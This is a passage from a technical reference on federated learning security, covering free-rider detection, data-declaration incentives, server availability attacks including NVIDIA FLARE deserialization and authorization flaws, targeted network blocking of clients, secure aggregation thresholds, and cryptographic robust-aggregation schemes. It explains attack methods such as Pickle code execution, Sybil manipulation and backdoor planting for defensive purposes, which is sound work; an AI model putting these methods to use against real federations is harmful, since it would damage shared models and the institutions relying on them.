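Some methods avoid test data by comparing each client's update with the average, assuming that useful updates resemble it. Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues (2026), in *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, tested one such method, CGSV, in a federation where one client held classes that the others mostly lacked, as a hospital specialising in rare diseases might. On CIFAR-10, the model trained with CGSV recognised none of the rare classes, while the model trained with equal weighting recognised 40%.

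CGSV was good at finding a free rider when no such specialist was present. When both were present, it gave the free rider a lower score than an honest client in only 8% of comparisons, so punishing the lowest scorers would usually have meant punishing the wrong participant.

Ukaye and colleagues' own method, CELM, examines each class separately. For every client and class, the server starts with random noise and adjusts it to get the strongest possible response for that class from the client's model. A strong response suggests that the client has trained on real examples of the class. The server then divides the credit for each class among the clients, so the only client with a rare disease gets most of the credit for it. Accuracy on the rare classes rose to 61%, and the method ranked the free rider below the honest clients in almost every comparison.

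These tests had only five or six clients, and the researchers assumed that none would try to deceive the server. CELM also fixes the scores after the first 5% of rounds to save computation. In a 200-round training run, a client could work honestly for ten rounds, then stop training and keep its weight for the other 190. Nakamura's round-by-round check would be a useful addition.

### Paying by declared data

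Suppose three hospitals with 1,000 records each share $90,000 in proportion to the records they declare. If all are honest, each receives $30,000. If one declares 8,000, it receives $72,000 and the others get $9,000 each. Lying takes no extra work and also gives the hospital more weight in the average. Once the others suspect it, they have a reason to exaggerate as well.

Audits can remove the incentive to lie only if the penalty is large enough. If the federation audits one declaration in ten and takes back the extra $42,000 from anyone it catches, it must also fine them more than $378,000 to make lying unprofitable on average.

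The auditor has to count distinct patients, because a hospital could store each of its 1,000 records eight times and truthfully report 8,000 rows. A score based only on the amount of data can't detect this duplication. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) tested a free rider that duplicated a very small dataset until it was as large as the average client's.

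An alternative is to pay clients for their measured contributions, which gives them a reason to provide useful data but also to manipulate the measurement. *Incentivizing Data Contribution in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) analyses how sharing profits in this way affects how much data companies choose to contribute.

Real federations rely more on contracts. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on federations of organisations. All their projects ran within established relationships, under contracts that set out what data members should provide and the penalties for violations. Some members worried that those with less data would benefit unfairly. One simple remedy was to require everyone to bring a similar amount, but that would exclude a small clinic with rare cases.

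### When to exclude a participant

Leaving a suspicious update out of one round does little harm if the client is honest, but expelling a member can deprive the federation of data that nobody else has. The operator should therefore expel a member only for behaviour that honest training can't plausibly explain.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The client returns exactly the model it received | The training program failed to run | Ignore the update; exclude the client if this continues after a warning |
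| The update repeats the last global change almost exactly | A software fault that resends old results | The same |
| The update cancels the others' last contributions in round after round | Conflicting data, though this would rarely cancel them so precisely | Clip it at once; exclude the client if an audit finds no fault |
| An audit finds far fewer distinct records than the client declared | A counting mistake | Correct the count; exclude the client if it lied |
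| A low contribution score, or updates unlike the others | Rare data, or data that another client also holds | Enquire |
| Small, late or missing updates | A slow machine, little data, or a model that already fits the client's data | Enquire, and consider a longer deadline |
| A flag from an automatic detector | Chance, or unusual data | Enquire |

Repeated flags do not prove that a client is dishonest, because an honest client with unusual data may look suspicious in every round. Slow machines need particular care because they can be mistaken for free riders. A hospital with old computers may have valuable data but complete fewer training steps before the deadline, so its updates are small, like those of a free rider that does little training.

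An auditor can settle most of these cases without moving any data. Each member keeps a record of the examples and random settings it used in every round. The auditor visits, picks a past round and reruns the training on the member's machines. If the result differs from the original update by more than rounding error, the member has to explain why. The auditor should also trace a sample of the examples back to real patients or customers, since a member could have trained on invented ones.

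*A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) argues that institutions can sometimes tolerate free riding if it keeps a member with more diverse data in the federation, because this can make the model fairer. The members should agree in advance on such exceptions and on what an expelled member may do with the model, since it will still have the last copy it downloaded.

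## Keeping the server running under attack

A federation can keep training if it loses a client, but not if it loses its server. An attacker who wants to stop or spoil training can attack the server directly, disrupt a round from inside or block some of the clients.

| Method | What the attacker needs | What the federation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding the server with traffic | Many machines, but no account | All training while the flood lasts |
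| Exploiting a flaw in the server's software | A connection to the server, and sometimes an account | Possibly control of the server and everything on it |
| Stalling a round from inside | Clients that the server has accepted | One round, or every round if the attack continues |
| Cutting selected clients off the network | Control of part of the network, or a radio near the clients | What the model would have learned from those clients |

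An outage halts training, but clients can usually keep using the last model they downloaded. For example, after a week without the server, a keyboard app can still suggest words using a week-old model. An outage does more harm if the model has to keep up with rapid change, as in fraud detection, or if it runs only on the server.

### Floods of traffic

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many machines send the server more traffic than it or its connection can handle. Raj P V and colleagues warn that such attacks on federated servers can go undetected while clients struggle to connect. They also note that one study uses "denial of service" to mean poisoning by Sybils, which damages the model but leaves the server running. A defence against such poisoning may not help against a flood of traffic.

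A federated server handles heavy traffic even on a normal day. Google's early word predictor is about 20 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so a round with 5,000 phones involves about 100 gigabytes of downloads and the same amount of uploads. An attacker with an account can exploit this by sending requests of a few hundred bytes, each of which makes the server send 20 megabytes.

Limiting each account to one or two downloads per round stops this attack. Limits per internet address are cruder, since many honest users in a hospital or on a mobile network may share one address. Neither limit helps if the flood fills the connection before the server can read the requests. The operator then needs a network provider or filtering service with enough capacity to absorb the traffic. A federation of institutions can also put its server on a private network that only members can reach. After an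 outage, clients should wait a random time before reconnecting, since they may overload the server if they all reconnect at once.

### The NVIDIA FLARE flaws

An attacker who finds a flaw in the server's software may need only a few messages instead of a flood. FLARE, NVIDIA's open-source software for running federations, has had several serious flaws of this kind. In April 2026, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) announced three, all fixed in version 2.7.2.

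The most serious was in the dashboard's user management and authentication system. NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) rates it 9.8 out of 10, because an attacker could exploit it easily over the network, without an account or any action by a user. NVIDIA classifies it as an "authorization bypass through user-controlled key", a type of flaw in which software looks up whatever record a request names without checking whether the sender has a right to it. On a badly written shopping site, for example, a customer could change order number 1001 to 1002 in the web address and see someone else's order. In FLARE, an attacker could gain extra privileges, read or alter data, run code or cause a denial of service.

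FLARE also had a flaw in how it decodes messages. According to NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), a malicious message could make the software run the attacker's code. The flaw has a slightly lower rating, 8.8, because the attacker needs a low-privilege account, such as an ordinary participant's. An identity check therefore keeps outsiders from exploiting it, but doesn't stop a dishonest member or someone with a stolen key.

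*NVIDIA Flare SDK Improper Input Validation Path Traversal (CVE-2026-24204)* (stack.watch, 2026) describes the third flaw, which could let someone with an account read information by giving the software a manipulated file path. This flaw did not threaten availability.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the dashboard and decoding flaws the day after NVIDIA published them. It recorded no exploitation of either but judged that attackers could automate an attack on the dashboard. Operators with an older version should update it, and all operators should keep the dashboard off the public internet.

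FLARE had similar decoding flaws in 2022. GitHub's *GHSA rcxc 3w2m mp8h* describes one in the certificate management module, which NVIDIA fixed in version 2.1.2. *CVE-2022-34668* (2022), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes another that affected versions before 2.1.4. Both flaws were rated 9.8 and could let an attacker with no privileges run code on the machine or stop it from working.

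### Why decoding messages is a recurrent danger

To send an update, a client converts its arrays, labels and counts into a string of bytes, and the server rebuilds the update from those bytes. The 2022 flaws came from Pickle, Python's standard tool for this conversion. A Pickle message can include instructions for rebuilding an object, and the receiving program carries them out. A malicious client can therefore send an instruction to delete files or open a connection to the attacker's machine. NVIDIA now warns that Pickle can execute arbitrary code during decoding.

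Version 2.1.4 replaced Pickle with MessagePack, according to Vulners' *GHSA 6QV6 Q77G 7QM6*. MessagePack handles only simple types, such as numbers, text and lists, so NVIDIA built a layer called FOBS on top of it to let developers send more complex objects. NVIDIA's *Message Serialization* explains that FOBS uses small programs called decomposers to break objects into simple parts and put them back together. A date, for example, might become a list of numbers.

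This flexibility brought back part of the danger. Before the 2026 fix, a participant could send a message naming a legitimate decomposer and a Python class of their choice, and the server would load that class. The server now checks the class name against a list of approved types before loading it. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.7.0* had already listed two other fixes for unsafe decoding, one of which replaced a function for loading PyTorch models.

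The problem is likely to recur because a federated server has to accept complicated messages from machines it doesn't control, and each new kind of model or data creates pressure to accept more. Encrypting the connection doesn't help when the sender is a member, and secure aggregation doesn't help either, because the server decodes each masked update before adding it to the others. An attacker who can run code on the server can also do anything a malicious server could, which may be more harmful than stopping the training.

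The server is safest if it accepts only plain arrays of numbers and checks their size before decoding them. It can also decode messages in a separate process that has no access to its keys, so a malicious message does less damage.

Ordinary bugs threaten availability too. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bugs in Open-Source Federated Learning Frameworks*, Shao, Gao and colleagues (2023) classified 1,119 bugs from 17 frameworks. Of these, 341 caused crashes, 18 caused hangs and 11 were security vulnerabilities. About two thirds of all the bugs were in supporting parts such as utilities and examples. Operators should therefore test the whole installation and remove the parts they don't need.

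### Stalling a round from inside

An accepted client can delay a round by answering late or not at all. If the server waits for everyone, one silent client can stop training. A deadline limits the delay but doesn't remove it. Suppose a round normally takes 5 minutes and the deadline is 30 minutes. A client that always answers after 29 minutes makes training take almost six times as long.

The server can reduce this delay by inviting spare clients and closing the round once it has enough updates. If it needs 100 updates and invites 120 clients, an attacker must control at least 21 of them to hold up the round. However, both this method and a short deadline leave out slow clients. *Armadillo* (2025) points out that the dropout rate depends on how long the server waits.

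A malformed update can do more damage than a missing one. Computers use a special value, "not a number", for results such as zero divided by zero, and any sum that includes it is also "not a number". Under plain averaging, a single such entry in one update therefore makes the corresponding model parameter useless. The server should reject any update that has the wrong number of entries, contains values that aren't finite numbers or exceeds the clipping limit.

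Secure aggregation hides the values the server would need to check. In the earlier example, three masked numbers, 14, 0 and 4, added up to 18. If the third client sends 54 instead of 4, the total is 68, and the server can't tell from these numbers which client caused the error. *Armadillo* adds cryptographic checks on the hidden inputs. Its published parameters assume that at most 5% of clients are malicious and at most 5% drop out.

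### When too many clients drop out

A round of secure aggregation fails if fewer than a set number of clients remain to help remove the masks of those that dropped out. *SoK* (2026), a review of protocols that combine cryptography with differential privacy, notes that phones can easily drop out of such rounds.

Suppose a round has 100 clients and a recovery threshold of 67. If 33 clients drop out, the other 67 can supply just enough shares, but if one more drops out, the round fails. The server then can't recover even a partial sum, so the federation loses the work of the 66 remaining clients.

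A lower threshold would keep more rounds alive but give a dishonest server more room to cheat. By lying about who dropped out, the server could try to collect both of the secrets that hide a victim's update. Each honest client releases a share of only one, but a client that colludes with the server releases both. With $n$ clients, $c$ colluders and a threshold of $t$, the server can collect at most $n + c$ shares and needs $2t$, so the protocol is safe from this trick if

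$$2t > n + c.$$

| Threshold with 100 clients | Dropouts tolerated | Colluding clients tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 1 |
| 67 | 33 | 33 |
| 80 | 20 | 59 |

Inviting spare clients without raising the threshold lets a round survive more dropouts but tolerate fewer colluders. With 120 clients and a threshold of 67, the round survives 53 dropouts but tolerates only 13 colluders. *TAPAS* (2026) uses two servers but still requires dropouts and corrupted clients together to make up less than a third of all clients. If 20 of 100 clients are corrupt, it can tolerate at most 13 dropouts.

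Ordinary dropouts make it much easier for an attacker to make a round fail. Suppose an attacker owns 20% of registered phones, and none of these phones answer when the server selects them. With a threshold of 67, the attacker needs 34 of the 100 phones in a round to make it fail, which happens by chance less than once in 1,000 rounds. If 10 honest phones also drop out, the attacker needs only 24, which happens in nearly one round in five.

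When a round fails, the server can repeat it with other phones. A group of ten hospitals with a threshold of 7 has no other members to call on, so no round can finish while any four are absent. The operator should therefore record who was missing from each failed round. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues recommend tracking dropouts over time, because malicious clients may withdraw at critical stages of training.

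### Cutting selected clients off the network

An attacker can also block other people's clients, and may choose the ones whose data matters most. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a government that controls part of the network and wants a word predictor to work badly in a minority language. Encryption hides the updates, but the attacker can still see which clients communicate with the server in each round. An attacker that joins as an ordinary client also receives the global model.

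The attacker tests each new global model on its own examples of the target class, such as sentences in that language. Suppose the error falls by 0.3 after a round with clients A and B, falls by 0.1 after a round with A and C, and rises by 0.2 after a round with B and C. The average improvement is 0.2 in A's rounds, 0.05 in B's and −0.05 in C's. The attacker concludes that A probably has the most useful data and drops A's traffic from then on.

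Severi and colleagues simulated this attack on three datasets. The handwritten-digit simulation had 100 clients and the other two had 60 each. In all three, 15 clients held examples of the target class. The attacker watched 30 rounds of encrypted traffic before dropping anything. The table gives the finished model's accuracy on the target class, averaged over four runs.

| Data | No attack | 5 chosen clients blocked | 10 chosen | 15 chosen | 15 random |
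|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 80% | 78% | 76% | 71% | 82% |
| Clothing images | 55% | 38% | 13% | 1% | 50% |
| Encyclopaedia articles | 53% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 45% |

Blocking clients at random did little harm, so the damage depended on choosing the important ones. Digits were harder to attack because the attacker identified fewer of these clients. When traffic was encrypted, overall accuracy fell by an average of only 1%, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy could miss the attack. The paper's introduction reports a fall from 87% to 17% for blocking five clients in a text task, but the results section and its table support the fall from 53% to 6%.

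Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker needs only the global model and the list of participants. In response, the server can use the same method to find helpful clients and select them more often. For example, if it doubled the selection rate of the 15 most helpful clients out of 60, they would fill half the places instead of a quarter. Severi and colleagues report that this defence raised accuracy on the target class to 96% in the text task, above its level before the attack. However, the server needs its own examples of the affected class, and the defence doesn't help if the attacker blocks every client with relevant data.

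*Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar disruption on real hardware. Ten Raspberry Pi computers stood in for drones and trained an image classifier over Wi-Fi with Flower, an open-source framework. The attacker sent the devices forged instructions to disconnect, which cut off two of them in round 5, four in round 6, six in round 7 and eight in round 8.

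Training rounds continued during the attack because the server accepted partial participation. After ten rounds, accuracy was 49.80% with the attack and 57.00% without it when the devices had evenly mixed data, and 39.63% and 55.38% when their data differed. Accuracy fell less on more powerful Jetson computers, but the attacker also disconnected a smaller share of them. Without an attack, the Jetsons did better with uneven data than with even data, which suggests that results varied considerably by chance between runs. Sabo and colleagues call for repeated trials.

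In a separate test with five devices, the attacker also had a copy of one device's private key. Flower rejected an impostor using that key while the real device was connected. After the attacker forced the real device offline, the server accepted the impostor within about a minute and used its updates in the next two rounds. The server's log showed only a routine dropout and a new connection.

The researchers had left 802.11w, which protects Wi-Fi against forged disconnect messages, turned off. Operators should turn it on where their devices support it. They should also investigate when a client reconnects from new hardware or an unusual place, since a valid key alone doesn't prove that the original device has returned.

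There is little evidence of real attacks on availability. Severi and colleagues simulated their federation, Sabo and colleagues used an isolated network, and CISA recorded no exploitation of the two FLARE flaws it assessed. These results show what an attacker could do but give little indication of how often such attacks happen.

### Checkpoints and standby servers

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the global model and anything else needed to resume training, such as the round number. If 500 rounds take ten days, a crash can lose about half an hour of work when the server saves after every round, or a whole day when it saves after every 50. If the federation uses differential privacy, repeating the lost rounds may also use up more of the privacy budget. The operator should keep several old checkpoints on another machine, because an intruder may have altered the latest one.

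A standby server shortens the outage. NVIDIA's *High Availability and Server Failover* states that the server was FLARE's single point of failure up to version 2.0. Version 2.1.0 introduced a service called the Overseer, which receives a signal from every server and client about every five seconds. If the active server misses several signals in a row, the Overseer switches to a standby, which loads the latest snapshot. FLARE's standard training procedure saves one after each round. Clients abandon their current task during the switch, so an attacker who keeps interrupting the active server can repeatedly destroy unfinished work.

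The Overseer also needs protection. If it fails, clients keep using the active server, but nothing can direct them to a standby if that server fails too. NVIDIA's *System Architecture* describes the Overseer, but NVIDIA's programming reference for version 2.7.2, *nvflare.ha package*, lists only a "dummy" Overseer agent. This suggests that the current version may no longer provide the older failover system, so operators should check which features their version includes.

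Flower offers a different design, still in preview, in which several copies of the server run at once and share a database. A load balancer sends each request to a working copy. According to Flower, the load balancer and database become critical infrastructure and need their own backups and monitoring.

Both designs help when one machine breaks, but they protect much less well against an attack. A flood can overwhelm the load balancer, and a malicious message that crashes one copy will probably crash the others, since they run the same software. If clients automatically resend failed messages, an attacker may only have to send the message once for it to reach every copy. The operator therefore has to be able to block a client quickly and restart from a clean installation.

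### Whether decentralisation solves the problem

Some designs spread the server's work over several parties instead of keeping standby copies, which can make outages more likely. Suppose each of two servers works 99% of the time and they fail independently. If either can do the whole job, the service is available 99.99% of the time. If the design instead protects privacy by splitting every update so that neither server can read it, training usually needs both, and they are available together only 98.01% of the time.

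Using several servers can also create privacy risks. In *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems*, Huang (2026) studied clients that take part in several learning tasks, each with its own server, and reuse the same data. Servers that colluded could combine the updates and reconstruct training data much better than one server alone. This result doesn't directly apply to standby copies of a server for a single task, but each copy that can read updates gives an intruder another place to steal them.

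Peer-to-peer training removes the central server. Each participant, or node, trains a model, sends it to its neighbours and averages it with the models they send back. If one node fails, the others can keep training. But as Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) explain in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, each node receives only a few models, which makes poisoning harder to resist. One attacker among 100 equal clients in a federation controls 1% of the average, whereas one malicious neighbour out of four controls a fifth of a node's average.

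FoolsGold, the defence that looks for similar updates, protected peer-to-peer training poorly in Werthenbach and Pouwelse's tests. Their replacement, SybilWall, spreads information about models beyond immediate neighbours so that nodes can recognise more Sybils. It made large numbers of Sybils less useful, but attackers with fewer Sybils had more success. Peer-to-peer training also lets every neighbour study a node's individual model, which only the server can do in a conventional federation.

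In decentralized federated learning, an attacker's position in the network matters too. Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, tested a method that spreads malicious nodes out. With 100 nodes and five attackers, the method identifies the 20 or so nodes around each possible position and chooses positions whose surroundings overlap as little as possible. A refined version, which also considers how well connected each node is, did the most damage in most of the networks tested. Its advantage over other placements typically ranged from 14.5% to 46.2%. Such planning doesn't help an attacker in a conventional federation, because every client connects to the same server.

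A blockchain can replace the server's records and some of its work, but it needs its own machines. *B2SFL* (Guo, Meese and colleagues, 2023) describes a design for predicting road traffic. Roadside computers train models and store the encrypted parameters on regional blockchains. Groups of computers average the parameters without decrypting them, then store the result on a higher-level blockchain. Guo and colleagues note that several earlier blockchain designs had no performance tests, and that another still relied on a single leader node for its cryptography.

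The proposed blockchain design depends on "orderer" nodes, which decide the sequence of entries. If five orderers need a majority to agree, the system can survive the loss of two but not three. An attacker can flood these nodes or exploit a flaw in the software they share. The design also assumes that participants are honest, so the blockchain can store a poisoned update unaltered.

Decentralisation makes most sense when the members don't want any one party to run the server. If availability is the only concern, a group of hospitals would usually do better with a conventional server at one hospital and a standby at another. The standby should have the latest checkpoint and its own internet connection, and the hospitals should practise switching between the two servers.

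## Combining the protections in one system

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server, but the median, Krum and FoolsGold work only if the server can read those updates. An operator therefore can't combine secure aggregation with any of these defenses simply by turning both on.

Suppose five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −20. The median is 1.0. With secure aggregation, the server receives only the total, −16. It would receive the same total if all five clients had sent −3.2, but the median would then be −3.2. The server therefore cannot determine the median from the total.

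One low-overhead compromise is to run secure aggregation in small groups and take the median of the group averages. With 1,000 clients in groups of ten, the server sees 100 averages and no single update. But 50 attackers in separate groups can spoil half the averages, and nine Sybils in one group can expose the tenth member's update. More ambitious designs require clients to prove that their hidden updates meet certain conditions, calculate on encrypted updates, or let a sealed program read the updates.

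### Proving that a hidden update is small

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, chose to enforce a size limit, because running the more complex rules on hidden updates would require prohibitively expensive cryptography among all the clients. Their system, also called RoFL, adds two steps to secure aggregation:

1. For each parameter $w$ of its update, the client sends a commitment $g^w h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are public and $r$ is the client's secret mask. The commitment hides $w$, and the client can't change $w$ afterwards.
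2. The client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it.

If the limit is 6, a client can produce a valid proof for an update of 5 but not for an update of 10. The masks still cancel in the total.

For a model of 262,000 parameters, a fast cloud machine took 154 seconds to prove that each parameter was within a limit and 157 seconds to prove that the update's total length was within a limit. A weaker machine took about three times as long. Each client uploaded 51 or 75 megabytes instead of about one, and the server spent about 20 seconds checking each client.

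Spot checks reduce the computing time. The server chooses which parameters to check after the client has committed to its whole update. If a harmful update must break the limit in at least 0.5% of its parameters, checking about 3,700 of the 262,000 misses it once in 100 million attempts. Proving then takes 9 seconds and checking takes 3, but the upload stays the same size. Spot checks don't work for a limit on total length, because a single enormous parameter can make the sum wrap round to a small number.

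Limiting the size of updates stops some backdoors but not others. In the tests, one attacker took part in rounds of 30 clients (handwritten digits) or 40 clients (small photographs). Without a limit, one scaled-up update was enough to plant a backdoor. A suitable limit prevented this. When the attacker then took part in every round with the limit in place, backdoors for common inputs, such as green cars, stayed below 10% success. Backdoors for rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style, reached 50% after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on photographs. Such an attacker only has to train on mislabelled examples and otherwise follow the rules, so a proof that its updates are within the size limit can't expose it.

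Attackers can also manipulate the limit. Honest updates shrink as training proceeds, so Lycklama and colleagues set the limit at 1.5 times the median size that clients report. The server doesn't verify those reports. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Deshmukh (2024) proposed two Sybil attacks on RoFL. In one, Sybils report large sizes to raise the limit. If 40 of 100 clients do this, the median moves from about the 30th smallest of the 60 honest sizes to about the 50th. With 51 Sybils, the attacker can set the median to any value. In the other, Sybils train together on rare inputs, so that some Sybils are present in most rounds.

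Deshmukh did not implement or test these attacks, and expects the model to deteriorate measurably before there are enough Sybils to control the median. The attacks are still plausible, because both follow from weaknesses already measured or acknowledged in the RoFL experiments. An admission check makes both harder, and a fixed ceiling on the limit stops the first from escalating.

Lycklama and colleagues claim that RoFL protects updates even from a malicious server, but *Armadillo* points out that this claim has no formal proof once the protocol includes its size checks. RoFL may also have to abandon a round when a client cheats, so a single attacker can waste everyone's work. Armadillo instead removes cheating clients and continues the round. It needs three exchanges of messages, while the closest earlier design typically needs 9 to 13.

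Armadillo is meant for small models. For a model with about 16,000 parameters, each client uploads 660 kilobytes and spends about 15 seconds on proofs, using one core of a recent Apple processor. Each additional client takes the server about 15 milliseconds.

### Running robust rules on encrypted updates

*PRoVeFL* (July 2026) supports Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, but it needs at least two servers, one of them honest. Clients use homomorphic encryption, which lets a machine calculate with numbers it can't read. The servers each hold part of the key and can decrypt only together. They decrypt the numbers only after these have been multiplied by a random factor that no single server knows.

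Suppose three updates are 1.0, 1.1 and −20 and the factor is 7. The servers decrypt the differences between pairs, multiplied by the factor, and get −0.7, 147 and 147.7. They can see that the third update is far from the others without seeing any of the updates. Each server also checks the other's arithmetic and stops decrypting if a check fails.

The table gives the data exchanged with two servers and a model of 100,000 parameters.

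| Rule | 10 clients | 200 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | 5 MB | 5 MB |
| FLTrust | 26 MB | 527 MB |
| Trimmed mean | 61 MB | 5.9 GB |
| Krum | 110 MB | 26.2 GB |

The rules that compare pairs of clients are practical for ten hospitals but take a great deal of computation for thousands of phones. For enforcing a limit on the size of updates to a model with 818,000 parameters, the paper reports about 1 second for PRoVeFL and 4,742 seconds for RoFL. That comparison is unfair to RoFL because the 4,742 seconds matches its slowest version, after subtracting the time for an ordinary training round. By the same subtraction, the version with spot checks adds 233 seconds. PRoVeFL is still much faster, but part of its speed comes from assuming a second, independent server.

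The published design also has two privacy problems. First, the random factor hides the size of the differences but not their proportions, so the servers learn the direction in which two clients' updates differ. Geiping and colleagues' reconstruction attack used only a gradient's direction. The second problem is more serious. To make the arithmetic checkable, each client publishes $g^u$ for every parameter $u$ of its update, and everyone knows $g$. If clients round their parameters to one of 65,536 values, anyone can compute $g^u$ for every possible value and see which result matches the published one. RoFL prevents this by including the secret $r$ in each commitment. Hospitals shouldn't rely on PRoVeFL until it does something similar.

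Cai, Han and Meng (2025), in *VFEFL*, keep to one server. They use functional encryption, in which a key reveals one chosen calculation on the encrypted data and nothing else. The server trains a baseline model $W_0$ on a clean dataset of its own. Each client encrypts its local model $W_i$ and proves that it has correctly computed the weight

$$y_i = \frac{\langle W_i, W_0\rangle}{\langle W_i, W_i\rangle},$$

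where the brackets mean multiplying matching parameters and adding the results. Negative weights become zero. The server decrypts only the weighted sum and rescales it to the baseline's length.

If the baseline is (3, 4) and a client's model is (6, 8), the weight is 50/100 = 0.5 and the client contributes (3, 4). A client that sends (600, 800) gets a weight of 0.005 and also contributes (3, 4), so scaling up its model doesn't increase its contribution. A client that sends (−3, −4) contributes nothing.

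The scheme is slow. In a laptop test using handwritten digits, each client spent 99 seconds training its model and 88 seconds encrypting it and proving the result. The server then needed about 27 minutes to check the proofs and decrypt the sum. The server also needs a valid share of the key from every client, so one client can stop a round by refusing to send its share.

Cai and colleagues report high accuracy when 20% of clients tried to degrade the model, but their mathematical guarantee is very weak. It only ensures that the distance between the resulting model and the best model is at most twice the best model's length, which a model with every parameter set to zero would satisfy. The rule also compares whole models rather than updates. All clients start from the same global model, so late in training a subtly harmful model will point in nearly the same direction as the baseline.

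Attested hardware makes most of this cryptography unnecessary. The attested program can read the updates and apply any robust rule, with an overhead below 2% of training time in Lei and colleagues' farm experiments.

| Design | Assumption about the server | Assumption about clients | What it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Checks proofs honestly; privacy against a malicious server is unproven | Few malicious clients in each round | Size |
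| Armadillo | Honest-but-curious | At most 5% malicious and 5% dropping out, at the published settings | Size |
| PRoVeFL | Two or more servers, at least one honest | Few enough attackers for the chosen rule | Order, distance and similarity |
| VFEFL | Honest-but-curious, with clean data | At least two honest, and all supply key shares | Size and direction, against the baseline |
| Attested hardware | Its operator can't break into the chip | Few enough attackers for the chosen rule | Anything the program can compute |

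### What the 1,200% figure measured

Encryption can increase the computation needed for training on heart recordings by up to 1,200%, according to *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (Zorz, October 2026). The figure comes from *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (Yüksel, 2026), a summary of a doctoral thesis at Istanbul Technical University. Yüksel divided 21,799 recordings from 18,869 patients among simulated hospitals and encrypted the hospitals' updates with CKKS, a form of homomorphic encryption. The increase depended on how the data was divided.

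| Division of the data | Added computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients at each site, same measurements | 30% | 97.82% |
| Same patients, different measurements at each site | 456% | 99.91% |
| Different patients, plus one site with heart-signal data on all of them | 58% | 98.18% |
| A mixed split in which one site also runs the server and holds the outcomes | 1,200% | 97.09% |

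A model trained on pooled data reached 98.46%. One of the divided versions beat it, so the small differences in accuracy probably mean little.

A job that takes 10 minutes without encryption would take 13 minutes in the first arrangement and 130 in the last. Most of the federations in this reference resemble the first, so the 30% increase is the relevant figure for them. The encryption protects updates from an honest-but-curious server but doesn't detect poisoning, so it gives the operator no defence against a dishonest hospital.

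### A design for ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals of similar size train a model of 100,000 parameters for 100 rounds, and each round takes five minutes. They know each other but don't fully trust whoever runs the server. Each hospital's update makes up a tenth of the average, so one dishonest hospital can do real harm, even if the size of each update is limited. They need a rule that compares updates, which makes attested hardware the most practical choice.

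1. An outside licensing body gives each hospital one certificate, and the members agree in a contract on audits and penalties.
2. Before each round, every hospital checks the attestation and compares a fingerprint of the global model with the others through a separate channel.
3. It trains on its own records and encrypts its update so that only the attested program can read it. All hospitals have equal weight, so nobody gains by declaring extra records.
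4. The program rejects malformed updates, clips the rest and applies the trimmed mean, removing two values at each end. It stops if fewer than seven hospitals have answered.
5. It releases the new model and saves a checkpoint on a standby machine at another hospital.

The median would also tolerate two dishonest members, but it works poorly with differential privacy. Suppose the hospitals clip a parameter to between −6 and 6, and one hospital changes its value from −6 to 6. The average of ten values moves by 1.2, while the trimmed mean can move by up to 2 and the median by up to 6. The noise must grow in proportion to the largest possible movement, so for the same privacy guarantee the median needs five times as much noise as the average, and the trimmed mean 1.67 times as much. The gap can be wider in a model with many parameters.

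Even with the trimmed mean, ten clients are too few for strong privacy with only a small loss of accuracy. In the earlier test with ten weather stations, even a weak privacy guarantee reduced accuracy somewhat under plain averaging. The hospitals should measure how much noise reduces accuracy on their own task. If a meaningful amount of noise would make the model too inaccurate, they should treat the finished model as patient data and keep it among themselves.

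The main remaining threat is a licensed hospital that keeps its updates within the honest range while slowly shifting the model or planting a backdoor for a rare input. Audits may find falsified records after the attack. The hospital that hosts the server could also try to break into the chip, so the members should choose the host with the least to gain from their data.

The hospital design adds little computing time. Training takes about 8 hours 20 minutes, and a 2% overhead adds 10 minutes. Homomorphic encryption, at 30% overhead, would add two and a half hours without providing any inspection. VFEFL's server would need about 45 hours even for the small digit model in its test. At four bytes per parameter, the hospital design's uploads and downloads total about 800 megabytes, whereas PRoVeFL with the trimmed mean would exchange about 6.1 gigabytes. The main drawbacks of the hospital design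 are the staff time needed for certificates, contracts, program reviews and audits, and any accuracy the trimmed mean loses on rare conditions.

### A design for a million phones

Suppose an operator trains Google's early word predictor, which has roughly 5 million parameters, on a million phones, selecting 1,000 per round for 500 rounds. Each selected phone's update counts for a thousandth of the round's average, so limiting the size of updates is enough to protect against a single attacker. That limit is hard to enforce when each update has roughly 5 million values and is hidden from the server.

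RoFL's upload size and verification time grow in proportion to the number of parameters. For a model this large, the measurements above imply that each phone would upload almost a gigabyte per round, and that the server would need about 16 hours on the test machine to verify 1,000 phones, even with spot checks. More machines could share the checking, but few users would accept the upload. Attested hardware is again the better choice at this size.

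Each phone passes device attestation, then decides at random whether to join. It checks a public log for the server program and encrypts its update so that only that program can read it. The program clips each update, gives every phone equal weight and adds central noise to the sum. It releases a result only if enough phones have taken part. Averaging over 1,000 phones instead of ten hospitals makes the noise in the average a hundred times smaller, so the phones can have much stronger privacy than the hospitals for the same loss of accuracy.

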